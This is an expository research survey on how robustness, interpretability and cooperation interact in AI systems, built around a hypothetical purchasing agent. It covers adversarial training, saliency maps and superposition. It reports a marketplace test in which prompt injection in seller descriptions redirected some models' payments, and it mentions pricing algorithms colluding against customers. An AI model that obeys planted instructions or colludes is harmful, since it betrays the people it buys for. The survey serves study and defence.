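# How robustness, interpretability and cooperation in AI systems affect one another

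## What are the three properties, and what would mutual support mean?

Robustness, interpretability and cooperation are three properties that researchers try to build into artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A robust system keeps its intended behaviour under attack, error or changed conditions. An interpretable system is one whose behaviour someone can understand. A cooperative system acts so that all parties do better than if each had pursued only its own immediate gain. Researchers mostly study the three separately and in different kinds of system. They study robustness largely in image classifiers, interpretability in classifiers and language models, and cooperation in games between agents. But some think the properties support one another, so that work on one also improves the others.

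One example can illustrate all three properties. Suppose a clinic connects a language model to its email, its suppliers' catalogues and a payment account, and the manager asks it to buy forty office chairs. This purchasing agent reads the offers, bargains with the suppliers' own software agents, places an order and gives the manager a reason for its choice. Such agents already exist. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a commercial rollout of shopping agents that was already under way, and in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) language models bargained as buyer and seller over real consumer products. The instructions can be loose, as in the experiments in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), which gave the agent only a description of the shopper in words, with no numeric limits, because people may well delegate their shopping that way.

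### Robustness, and against what

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) defines robustness broadly, as a model's ability to maintain its performance and reliability under a variety of conditions. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarises 380 papers and concludes that the notion is ill-defined. The general definition it reports concerns errors in a model's parameters, but the two main branches of research it describes, adversarial and natural robustness, both concern the model's inputs. Calling a system "robust" therefore means little without specifying what it is robust against.

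The purchasing agent may need to be robust to at least three things. Its inputs may contain small disturbances, such as a change planted by a seller or a digit blurred by a bad scan. Its conditions may change, as when an agent trained on ordinary invoices faces a shortage in which every price has tripled. Researchers call this distribution shift, because the data in use differ from the training data. Third, its partner may be hostile. A selling agent could bluff about a rival bid, and notice over twenty rounds that the buyer always gives way, without corrupting any input. That case doesn't fit well into either of the branches that Tocchetti and colleagues describe.

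*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested planted text directly by putting six kinds of manipulation into sellers' descriptions, including appeals to authority, claims of popularity and prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen3 model, prompt injections often redirected all payments to the manipulating seller, and the ordinary psychological tricks worked too. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the spread between models is more informative than any one score. The test also didn't cover sellers that adapt their bluffs from round to round.

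Most of what researchers know about robustness comes from images, where they can define a small change exactly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny changes suffice. If a model scores an image $x$ by a weighted sum, $w^\top x$, then adding a perturbation $\eta$ moves the score by $w^\top \eta$. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the score most by changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixels. With $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a change too small to see in any single pixel, ten pixels give a shift of 0.01 and a hundred thousand pixels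 give a shift of 100.

Close to any given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weights come from the gradient, which lists how fast the model's loss (its measure of error) rises as each pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel's value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After they added such images to the training data, the error rate on them fell to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

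That procedure is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner maximum is the highest loss $L$ that an attacker can cause with a perturbation $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than the radius $\varepsilon$. The expectation averages this loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the network parameters $\theta$ to make that average as small as possible. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

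Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small gradient steps and moving the image back inside the allowed radius after each one. Their evidence that this comes close enough is experimental. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

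The formula's guarantee applies only to perturbations inside the radius. That set is easy to define for pixels, but for the purchasing agent it would have to contain every way a seller might reword a product description without changing the product, and no simple distance measure captures that.

### Interpretability, and for whom

Interpretability is how far someone can understand why a system does what it does. It depends on who is trying to understand the system, just as robustness depends on what the system is meant to withstand. The clinic's manager wants to know why the agent passed over the cheapest chairs. A developer who suspects that the agent overpays for anything labelled "ergonomic" has to find the cause inside the network. The seller's agent needs to predict whether the buyer will honour a deal. It might be able to do that from the buyer's source code, which would be useless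 to the manager. A fluent explanation that satisfies the manager may have little to do with the computation that the developer finds. Cresswell and Tocchetti and colleagues both define explainability in terms of what people can understand, which leaves out AI agents such as the seller's.

One of the developer's oldest tools also uses gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan and colleagues approximated the score that a network gives to a class, such as "chair", by a weighted sum of the pixels near one particular image. The weights are the gradient of the class score, and a picture of them with the largest values brightest is called a saliency map. The map shows where a small change to the image would most alter the score, which doesn't quite explain why the score is high. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), therefore goes somewhat beyond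 the mathematics when it describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at".

Still, the clearest reason to expect some link between robustness and interpretability is that attacks and saliency maps both use the model's gradients. An attacker follows the gradient of the loss and a saliency map shows the gradient of the class score, so training that restrains one gradient will probably alter the other.

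Other methods analyze the activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. The purchasing agent might have a direction for "this supplier missed a delivery". A single neuron rarely corresponds to a single feature, partly because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

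Researchers separate the features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each set of activations $a$ as a sum $a \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are directions from a large dictionary and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. A person then inspects the inputs on which a direction is active and uses their judgement to name it.

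A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces one behaviour on its own, and its faithfulness is how closely it does so. Suppose the full agent scores an approved supplier ten points above an unapproved one. If a small set of its components still produces a nine-point gap when everything else is disabled, that set is a circuit for the preference, with 90% faithfulness on this measure. It may fail completely on any other behaviour.

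### Cooperation, and with whom

Suppose the purchasing agent and the seller's agent have agreed on forty chairs at a fair price. The seller can still cheat by shipping a cheaper model, and the buyer can cheat by inventing a complaint and holding back part of the payment. Game theorists model such situations with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. In each cell below, the buyer's payoff comes first.

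| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses the following common payoffs to study language models. If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The buyer does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for the seller. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

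Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good for the players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives an example involving trade, in which two people each own a cap in the colour the other prefers. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both would gain from a swap. Any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome or avoid this problem.

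Repeating the game is one way to sustain cooperation. Suppose the two agents expect to trade indefinitely, and a payoff in the next round counts $\gamma$ times as much as one now. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation is then worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting immediately is worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With these payoffs, cooperation is at least as good whenever $\gamma$ is one half or more. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn against relying too heavily on repetition, since some games happen only once and repeated games have many equilibria, including bad ones.

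They also show why cooperation within a team of agents needs separate attention, even when every member has nearly the right goal. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, which the agents split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and this continues until both choose 0. That is the only equilibrium, and each agent gets 2. If the clinic had one agent compare the offers and another check the contracts, a slight reward for doing less than the other could ruin the work of both.

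Cooperation with people is different. The manager needs an agent that asks when the order is unclear and accepts correction, and the two are not rivals over a price. Cooperation is also not always welcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to pricing algorithms that collude to keep prices high at customers' expense, which would make the clinic pay more.

### Six links, and four things a link can mean

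Three properties give three pairs, and each pair can run in two directions. For the purchasing agent the six links come to these questions:

- Robustness to interpretability: does training against doctored product descriptions make the agent's decisions easier to explain?
- Interpretability to robustness: is an agent that decides only from named criteria, such as price and delivery date, harder to fool?
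- Interpretability to cooperation: will a manager who sees the agent's reasons, or a seller's agent that can read its code, deal with it more readily?
- Cooperation to interpretability: if training rewards an agent for working well with partners, can people follow its behaviour more easily?
- Cooperation to robustness: do several agents that check one another catch a false offer that a single agent would accept?
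- Robustness to cooperation: can an agent that resists cheats afford to go on cooperating with everyone else?

A clear "yes" to one of these questions can mean four things. The weakest is that two properties occur together, for example that more robust models also tend to be easier to interpret. A third factor, such as smoother functions, could produce that pattern. A stronger claim is that training for one property changes the other. Researchers can test this by training the same model with and without that training and comparing the other property in the two versions.

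One property may also serve as a tool for obtaining the other. In *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026), for example, the developers use LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, to find input features that the network relies on but shouldn't. They suppress those features, add adversarial training and repeat the process. The interpretation can make the network more robust only if someone acts on it, and a fair test would compare the results with those of adversarial training alone.

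The strongest reading of mutual support is that one property is a precondition of the other, and a single counterexample refutes it. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe programs that cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because each can read the other's code (a program equilibrium). This route to cooperation requires readable code, but cooperation in general does not, since repeated play can sustain it between agents that see only each other's moves.

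### The claim as its proponents put it

The idea is about as old as adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in passing that the weights of their adversarially trained network had become "significantly more localized and interpretable", based on pictures of those weights. *Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), called two dimensions of trustworthy AI "accordant" when satisfying one can facilitate the other, or when the two promote each other. Its leading example was robustness and explainability. As evidence, it cited Etmann and colleagues, who found more interpretable saliency maps in robustly trained models, and Noack and colleagues, who found that training a model to have explainable gradients can make it more robust to attack.

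This evidence supports both directions, but so far it covers only adversarial perturbations and gradients, not a changed market or the reasons an agent gives its manager. Elsewhere in the survey, Liu and colleagues make the broader claim that the properties of trustworthy AI "complement and reinforce each other". But in their chapter on interactions, they list two accords and three conflicts, and allow that the same pair of properties may interact differently in different settings. Cresswell later responded to their optimism by cataloguing harmful interactions, though he grants that helpful ones exist.

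By 2023, AI safety research had expanded the claim into four connections between interpretability and adversarial examples. More interpretable networks are more robust, and the reverse is also true. Interpretability tools can guide the design of attacks, and a successful attack is good evidence that the tool's findings are real. Adversarial examples also help people interpret a network, because the inputs that fool it show something about how it works. Finally, studying a network's internal mechanisms and searching for attacks on them are similar ways to catch a model that behaves well in tests but has learned to misbehave on rare inputs.

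These four connections differ in kind. The mutual one between robust and interpretable networks is about properties that occur together or change together in training. The next two are about tools, and they could hold even if robust networks were no easier to read. The last is a common purpose, which two methods can share without either improving the other. Evidence for one connection therefore gives little support to the others. The mutual connection has also needed qualification since. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) cites a finding that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser and more stable when the input changes, but can make them less stable on the output side.

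Cooperation appears in neither version. Liu and colleagues do not include it among their six dimensions. Their closest topic is human agency and oversight, which they leave to future work. The argument for including cooperation comes from game theory, including results on programs that read each other's code. A claim that all three properties support one another therefore has to combine experiments on image classifiers with theorems about programs. The meaning of "interpretable" changes between the two, from a picture that a person can make sense of to source code that another program can check.

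## Does adversarial training make explanations of single predictions clearer?

Most of the evidence that robustness helps interpretability comes from saliency maps. After ordinary training, a classifier's map usually looks like random noise. After adversarial training, the bright pixels gather on the object. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported this as an unexpected benefit in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a study of the drawbacks of robustness. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates it with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, where only the adversarially trained network's gradients pick out the object's shape. Engstrom and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training also made it much easier to produce pictures of a network's internal features that a person could describe.

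The effect also appears without a map, when researchers adjust a photograph's pixels step by step to raise the score of another class. With an ordinary network, the result looks like a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained one, it closely resembles the new class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image. So adversarial training isn't the only way to get gradients that make sense to people, which researchers call perceptually aligned gradients.

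Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the effect. They measured how closely the map lines up with the image itself, treating each as a long list of pixel values. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w^\top x$, this alignment and robustness are the same thing. The map is $w$, and the shortest change that flips the decision has length

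$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\angle(x,w)|.$$

So among images of equal length, the map more closely resembles those whose classification is harder to flip. The connection is looser in deep networks, and Etmann and colleagues found it was stronger the closer a network was to linear. Resemblance to the image is an odd measure of an explanation, though, because a copy of the image would score perfectly without explaining the prediction.

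### Features that people can't see

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the maps are clearer because adversarial training makes a network ignore small pixel changes that people don't notice, so it responds to images more like a person does. This doesn't explain what the ordinary network was responding to.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network fooled by an adversarial example is responding to real patterns in the data. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y f(x+\delta)] > 0$. A non-robust feature is useful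 but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind.

To show that non-robust features exist and matter, they ran an experiment with deliberately wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training image, choose a target class, and change the image imperceptibly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Give the image the target class as its label. A bird that the classifier now takes for a cat enters the new training set as "cat", although a person still sees a bird.
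4. Train a fresh network on this set and test it on untouched, correctly labelled images.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that made each class's target the next class on the list. They also repeated the experiment on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
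| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives lower accuracy than random targets but stronger evidence. Every image labelled "cat" in that set shows a bird, so a network that learned from what people can see would call birds cats and fail the test. The trained network's accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which people can't see. With random targets the evidence is weaker, because faint visible cues can leak into the perturbations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such cues. Under the fixed rule, these cues would have to outweigh the image's plainly visible content, which points to the wrong answer.

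Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They modified the CIFAR-10 images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them without adversarial training. The new network reached 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 48.2% on attacked ones. A network trained the same way on the original images reached 4.5% on attacked images.

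Not every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built an attack that makes one network misclassify an image while ten similar networks still classify it correctly. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas an ordinary attack fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images, the network trained on them scored 2.5% on the normal test, far below chance. It had learned to match the images' visible content to the wrong labels, so it labelled birds as cats. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and are at least partly responsible for the vulnerability, so fixing the bugs won't remove it. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features.

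The share of adversarial examples that come from features depends on the strength of the attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack on one network also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If those outputs hardly changed, they called the attack a bug. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks counted as bugs under their loosest threshold when each pixel could change by up to 3/255 of its range. At 8/255, a common choice in this research, only 0.2% did.

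Adversarial training protected against both. On average, an attacker had to change the pixels about four times as much to disturb the features that the network relied on (0.051 of the pixel range instead of 0.013). Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to tolerate small changes in its own weights. It removed many bugs and gave some robustness to weak attacks, but the average change needed to disturb the features stayed at 0.013. If clearer maps come from more robust features, this kind of robustness shouldn't make maps clearer.

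### The linear case

A linear classifier shows why adversarial training discards weak features in particular. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$, lowers the correct class's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore amounts to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from the score:

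$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big].$$

Suppose a model has one weight of 3 and twenty weights of 0.1, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The absolute weights sum to 5, so the attacker can shift the score by 0.5, including 0.2 through the twenty weak weights. Whether the weak weights are worth keeping depends on how much they add to the score. If the strong pixel averages 0.5 in favour of the right class and each weak pixel averages 0.05, the normal score is $3 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1.6$, and the score under attack is 1.1. Removing the weak weights lowers the normal score to 1.5 but raises the score under attack to 1.2.

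Adversarial training would drop the weak weights that ordinary training would keep, because a pixel raises the average score under attack only if its average evidence for the right class is larger than $\varepsilon$. A linear classifier's saliency map is just its weights, so the map would go from twenty-one lit pixels to one. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the answer, while the robust one gave no weight to those whose correlation was too low.

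The result depends on the type of attack. If the attack is limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change (an $\ell_2$ attack) rather than by the change to each pixel (an $\ell_\infty$ attack), the shift is $\varepsilon$ times $\sqrt{3^2 + 20 \times 0.1^2} \approx 3.03$. The weak weights then account for about 1% of the shift instead of 40%, so removing them during training would bring little benefit.

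The drop from 1.6 to 1.5 is a small example of how adversarial training reduces accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this loss can be unavoidable. In their example, one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a great many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all their correlations with tiny changes. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four fifths of those cases right, which requires relying on the weak features over the strong one. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look exactly like these, but with the opposite label, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, or at most 19% overall. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate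 with or without the attack.

Adversarial training doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few examples, it raised ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added data, the benefit shrank and then reversed.

### From linear classifiers to networks

In a network the gradient changes from image to image, so there is no single list of weights to shrink. Lunk and colleagues, in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

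$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^m a_i \max(0,\, w_i^\top x + b_i).$$

They studied training that minimises the sum of three terms, $\widehat{R}(f) + \varepsilon\,\widehat{TV}_\varepsilon(f) + \lambda W$. The first is the average loss on $n$ training images. In the second, $\widehat{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$ is how far an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can push the network's output in the wrong direction, averaged over the images and divided by $\varepsilon$. The third is weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared weights.

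The theorem assumes two classes whose data have continuous densities and together cover the whole region of possible inputs. The loss must not change abruptly, which is true of cross-entropy, the usual loss. A classifier that always gives the same answer must do worse than the best one, and some infinitely wide network with a finite weight penalty must reach the lowest possible expected loss.

Now let $n$ and $m$ grow while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero at the same rate, but slowly enough. Setting $m = n$ and $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ works, for example. With probability one, the trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all functions that achieve this loss, it has the smallest value of

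$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the images, $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$, and $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the smallest weight penalty with which a network can compute $f$.

The $\ell_1$ norm arises as it did in the linear case, with the gradient in place of the weights. Close to an image, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change the output by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Penalizing this sum favours maps with a few large entries over maps with many small ones. An $\ell_2$ attack would lead to the Euclidean norm instead, and penalizing that norm does not favour such maps.

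Because $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, adversarial training does not reduce accuracy in the limit and only affects which of the equally good classifiers is learned. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which both labels are equally likely inside a square, so the data don't determine where the boundary runs there. Ordinary training produces a boundary that wiggles through the square to fit individual points, while adversarial training produces one that runs mostly parallel to the axes, so only one input matters at a time.

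In experiments on real images, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient and raised the share of entries close to zero. Both changes appeared even at small perturbation radii, where accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training. The share of small entries also rises if every entry shrinks by the same factor, so it doesn't show on its own that the gradient is sparser. Hoyer sparsity doesn't depend on the overall scale. It is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one differs from zero. For a network with one hidden layer that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the theorem's own objective.

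The difference is real but modest, and few gradient entries were exactly zero. The best support for the mechanism is a control with $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, which changed robustness and the gradient norm but left Hoyer sparsity about the same or slightly lower.

The result remains unproved for deep networks. The proof relies on a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, and no equivalent exists yet for ordinary deep networks. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to deep residual networks and to more than two classes. Their objective matches the one that Mądry and colleagues introduced only for certain losses, which don't include cross-entropy. In practice, developers use a fixed radius. The theorem also concerns networks that come very close to minimising the objective, which actual training may not find. The measurements on ResNets agree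 with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Sparse maps and aligned maps

A sparser map can still highlight the wrong pixels. The ResNet-50 in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* was trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and its gradients followed the object. Since $\ell_2$ training doesn't make maps sparser, something other than sparsity must explain this perceptual alignment.

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed two classes that form two bell-shaped clouds of points. Suppose a first feature averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a variance of 1. A second averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a variance of 0.01. Both features separate the classes equally well, but only the first differs enough between them for people to notice. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10, so its gradient points almost entirely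 along the feature that people would overlook. Training against an $\ell_2$ attack has roughly the effect of making every feature noisier. If it adds 1 to both variances, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, and the gradient points nearly straight from one class to the other. The exact formula is more complicated but blends the variances in the same way.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that alignment improves with robustness only up to a point, whereas this account suggests that it always improves. The paper compared gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the distribution of real images. For all three training methods it tried, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The best-aligned models were accurate and resisted mainly the changes that lead away from realistic images.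 One would expect a decline at the extreme, since a model that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust but its gradient is zero. By contrast, Hoyer sparsity kept rising with the training radius in Lunk and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of experiments are separate, but they suggest that a map can keep getting sparser after it has stopped getting more meaningful.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction by training classifiers to have aligned gradients. The classifiers became more robust, and their robustness increased as alignment improved. This suggests that gradient alignment is not merely a by-product of training on attacked images.

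### Is a clearer map a better explanation?

A saliency map is faithful if the pixels it highlights are the ones that drive the model's answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. On this view, an ordinary network's noisy map may be accurate, because the network uses faint patterns all over the image. Methods that tidy up the map afterwards hide those patterns. Adversarial training is a more promising way to get a map that is both clear and faithful, because it makes the network rely on those patterns less.

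But adversarial training also produces a different network. Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent uses an image classifier to check delivery photos for damaged chairs, and the classifier rejects one that looks fine. A clear map from an adversarially trained copy won't help the manager find out why, because the copy may have rejected the chair for other reasons or accepted it. For the copy's maps to explain the agent's decisions, she would have to replace the original with the copy and accept its errors. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues measured 95.25% accuracy after ordinary training and 90.83% after adversarial training, so the error rate nearly doubled. Accuracy under their stronger attack rose from zero to 70.9%. That may be worthwhile for a clinic that expects doctored photos, but it's a lot of accuracy to give up for a clearer map alone.

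A clean map also doesn't show that the answer is right. Lunk and colleagues computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The adversarially trained networks again gave sparser and more structured maps than the ordinary one. Someone judging by looks could find a map for a wrong class as convincing as one for the right class.

Another problem with reading gradients as reasons is that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses the gradients of robust classifiers to steer an image generator, cites a proof of this by Srinivas and Fleuret (2021). A simple way is to add the same function $g(x)$ to the score of every class. The classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so $g$ cancels out, but its gradient is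 added to the gradient of every score. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers should resist such changes because the attacks used in their training depend on gradients. But robust classifiers can't resist the addition of $g$, because it cancels out on attacked images too. Adding $g$ also leaves maps of the loss gradient, which Tsipras and colleagues used, unchanged. A more direct check of any map is to blank out the highlighted pixels and see whether the model's answer changes more than when one blanks out other pixels.

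Small training radii look like the best compromise, since Lunk and colleagues found that they made maps sparser with little loss of accuracy. But a small radius may not be enough to make the maps faithful. Crawford and colleagues found that disturbing the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network took an average change of 0.013, or a little over 3/255. A network trained against changes of 1/255 can therefore probably keep using many of those features. Its map would look cleaner even though the network still relied on patterns that people can't see.

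## Does adversarial training make a network's inner workings easier to trace?

A saliency map shows which pixels affect an answer, but not what the network does with them. To find out why the purchasing agent overpays for anything labelled "ergonomic", its developer would have to trace the computation layer by layer. Superposition, in which many features share the same neurons, makes this hard. Several researchers have proposed that superposition also makes networks vulnerable to attack. If it does, adversarial training should reduce it, and robust networks should be easier to trace. Experiments support parts of this argument, but adversarial training has simplified some networks and made others more complex.

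### How overlapping features could cause both problems

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition as representing features in overlapping directions from which a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated error. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it represents five features, their directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature also picks up some of the others. This interference does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, a purchasing agent seldom reads about a missed delivery, a forged certificate and a colour chart in the same sentence, so features for these would seldom interfere with one another.

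A neuron may respond to several unrelated features even when those features don't overlap. Two features at right angles don't interfere with each other, but if they lie along the diagonals between two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Less superposition therefore doesn't guarantee that each neuron responds to only one feature.

The argument about fragility starts from what a reading contains. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$ from the activations $h$ as

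$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The sum is the interference. Suppose fifty features each overlap the target by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. The target's reading rises by $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, although the attacker never touched the target itself. If the signs of the fifty changes were random, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be $\sqrt{50} \times 0.01$, or about 0.07.

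A network can learn to ignore shifts of 0.07. If it subtracts 0.2 from every reading and treats negative results as zero, ordinary interference disappears, but the attack still leaves 0.3. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks are vulnerable because training teaches them to suppress the interference that occurs on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can coordinate many small changes to produce far more.

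How much the attacker gains from overlap depends on how the attack is limited, as it did for the weak weights of a linear classifier. If each feature can change by at most 0.1, the attacker can move the target by 0.1 directly and by another 0.5 through the overlaps, for a total six times as large as without overlap. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best attack moves the target by $\sqrt{1 + 50 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.22$ times that length, only 22% more than without overlap. Heavier overlap raises this factor, which is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, for a hundred features spread as evenly as possible over twenty dimensions.

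### Does overlap cause vulnerability?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on very small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, they look more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, and an attacker can use every $\epsilon$. Sparser features led the networks to pack in more of them. As superposition formed, vulnerability to $\ell_2$ attacks more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks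 this explains.

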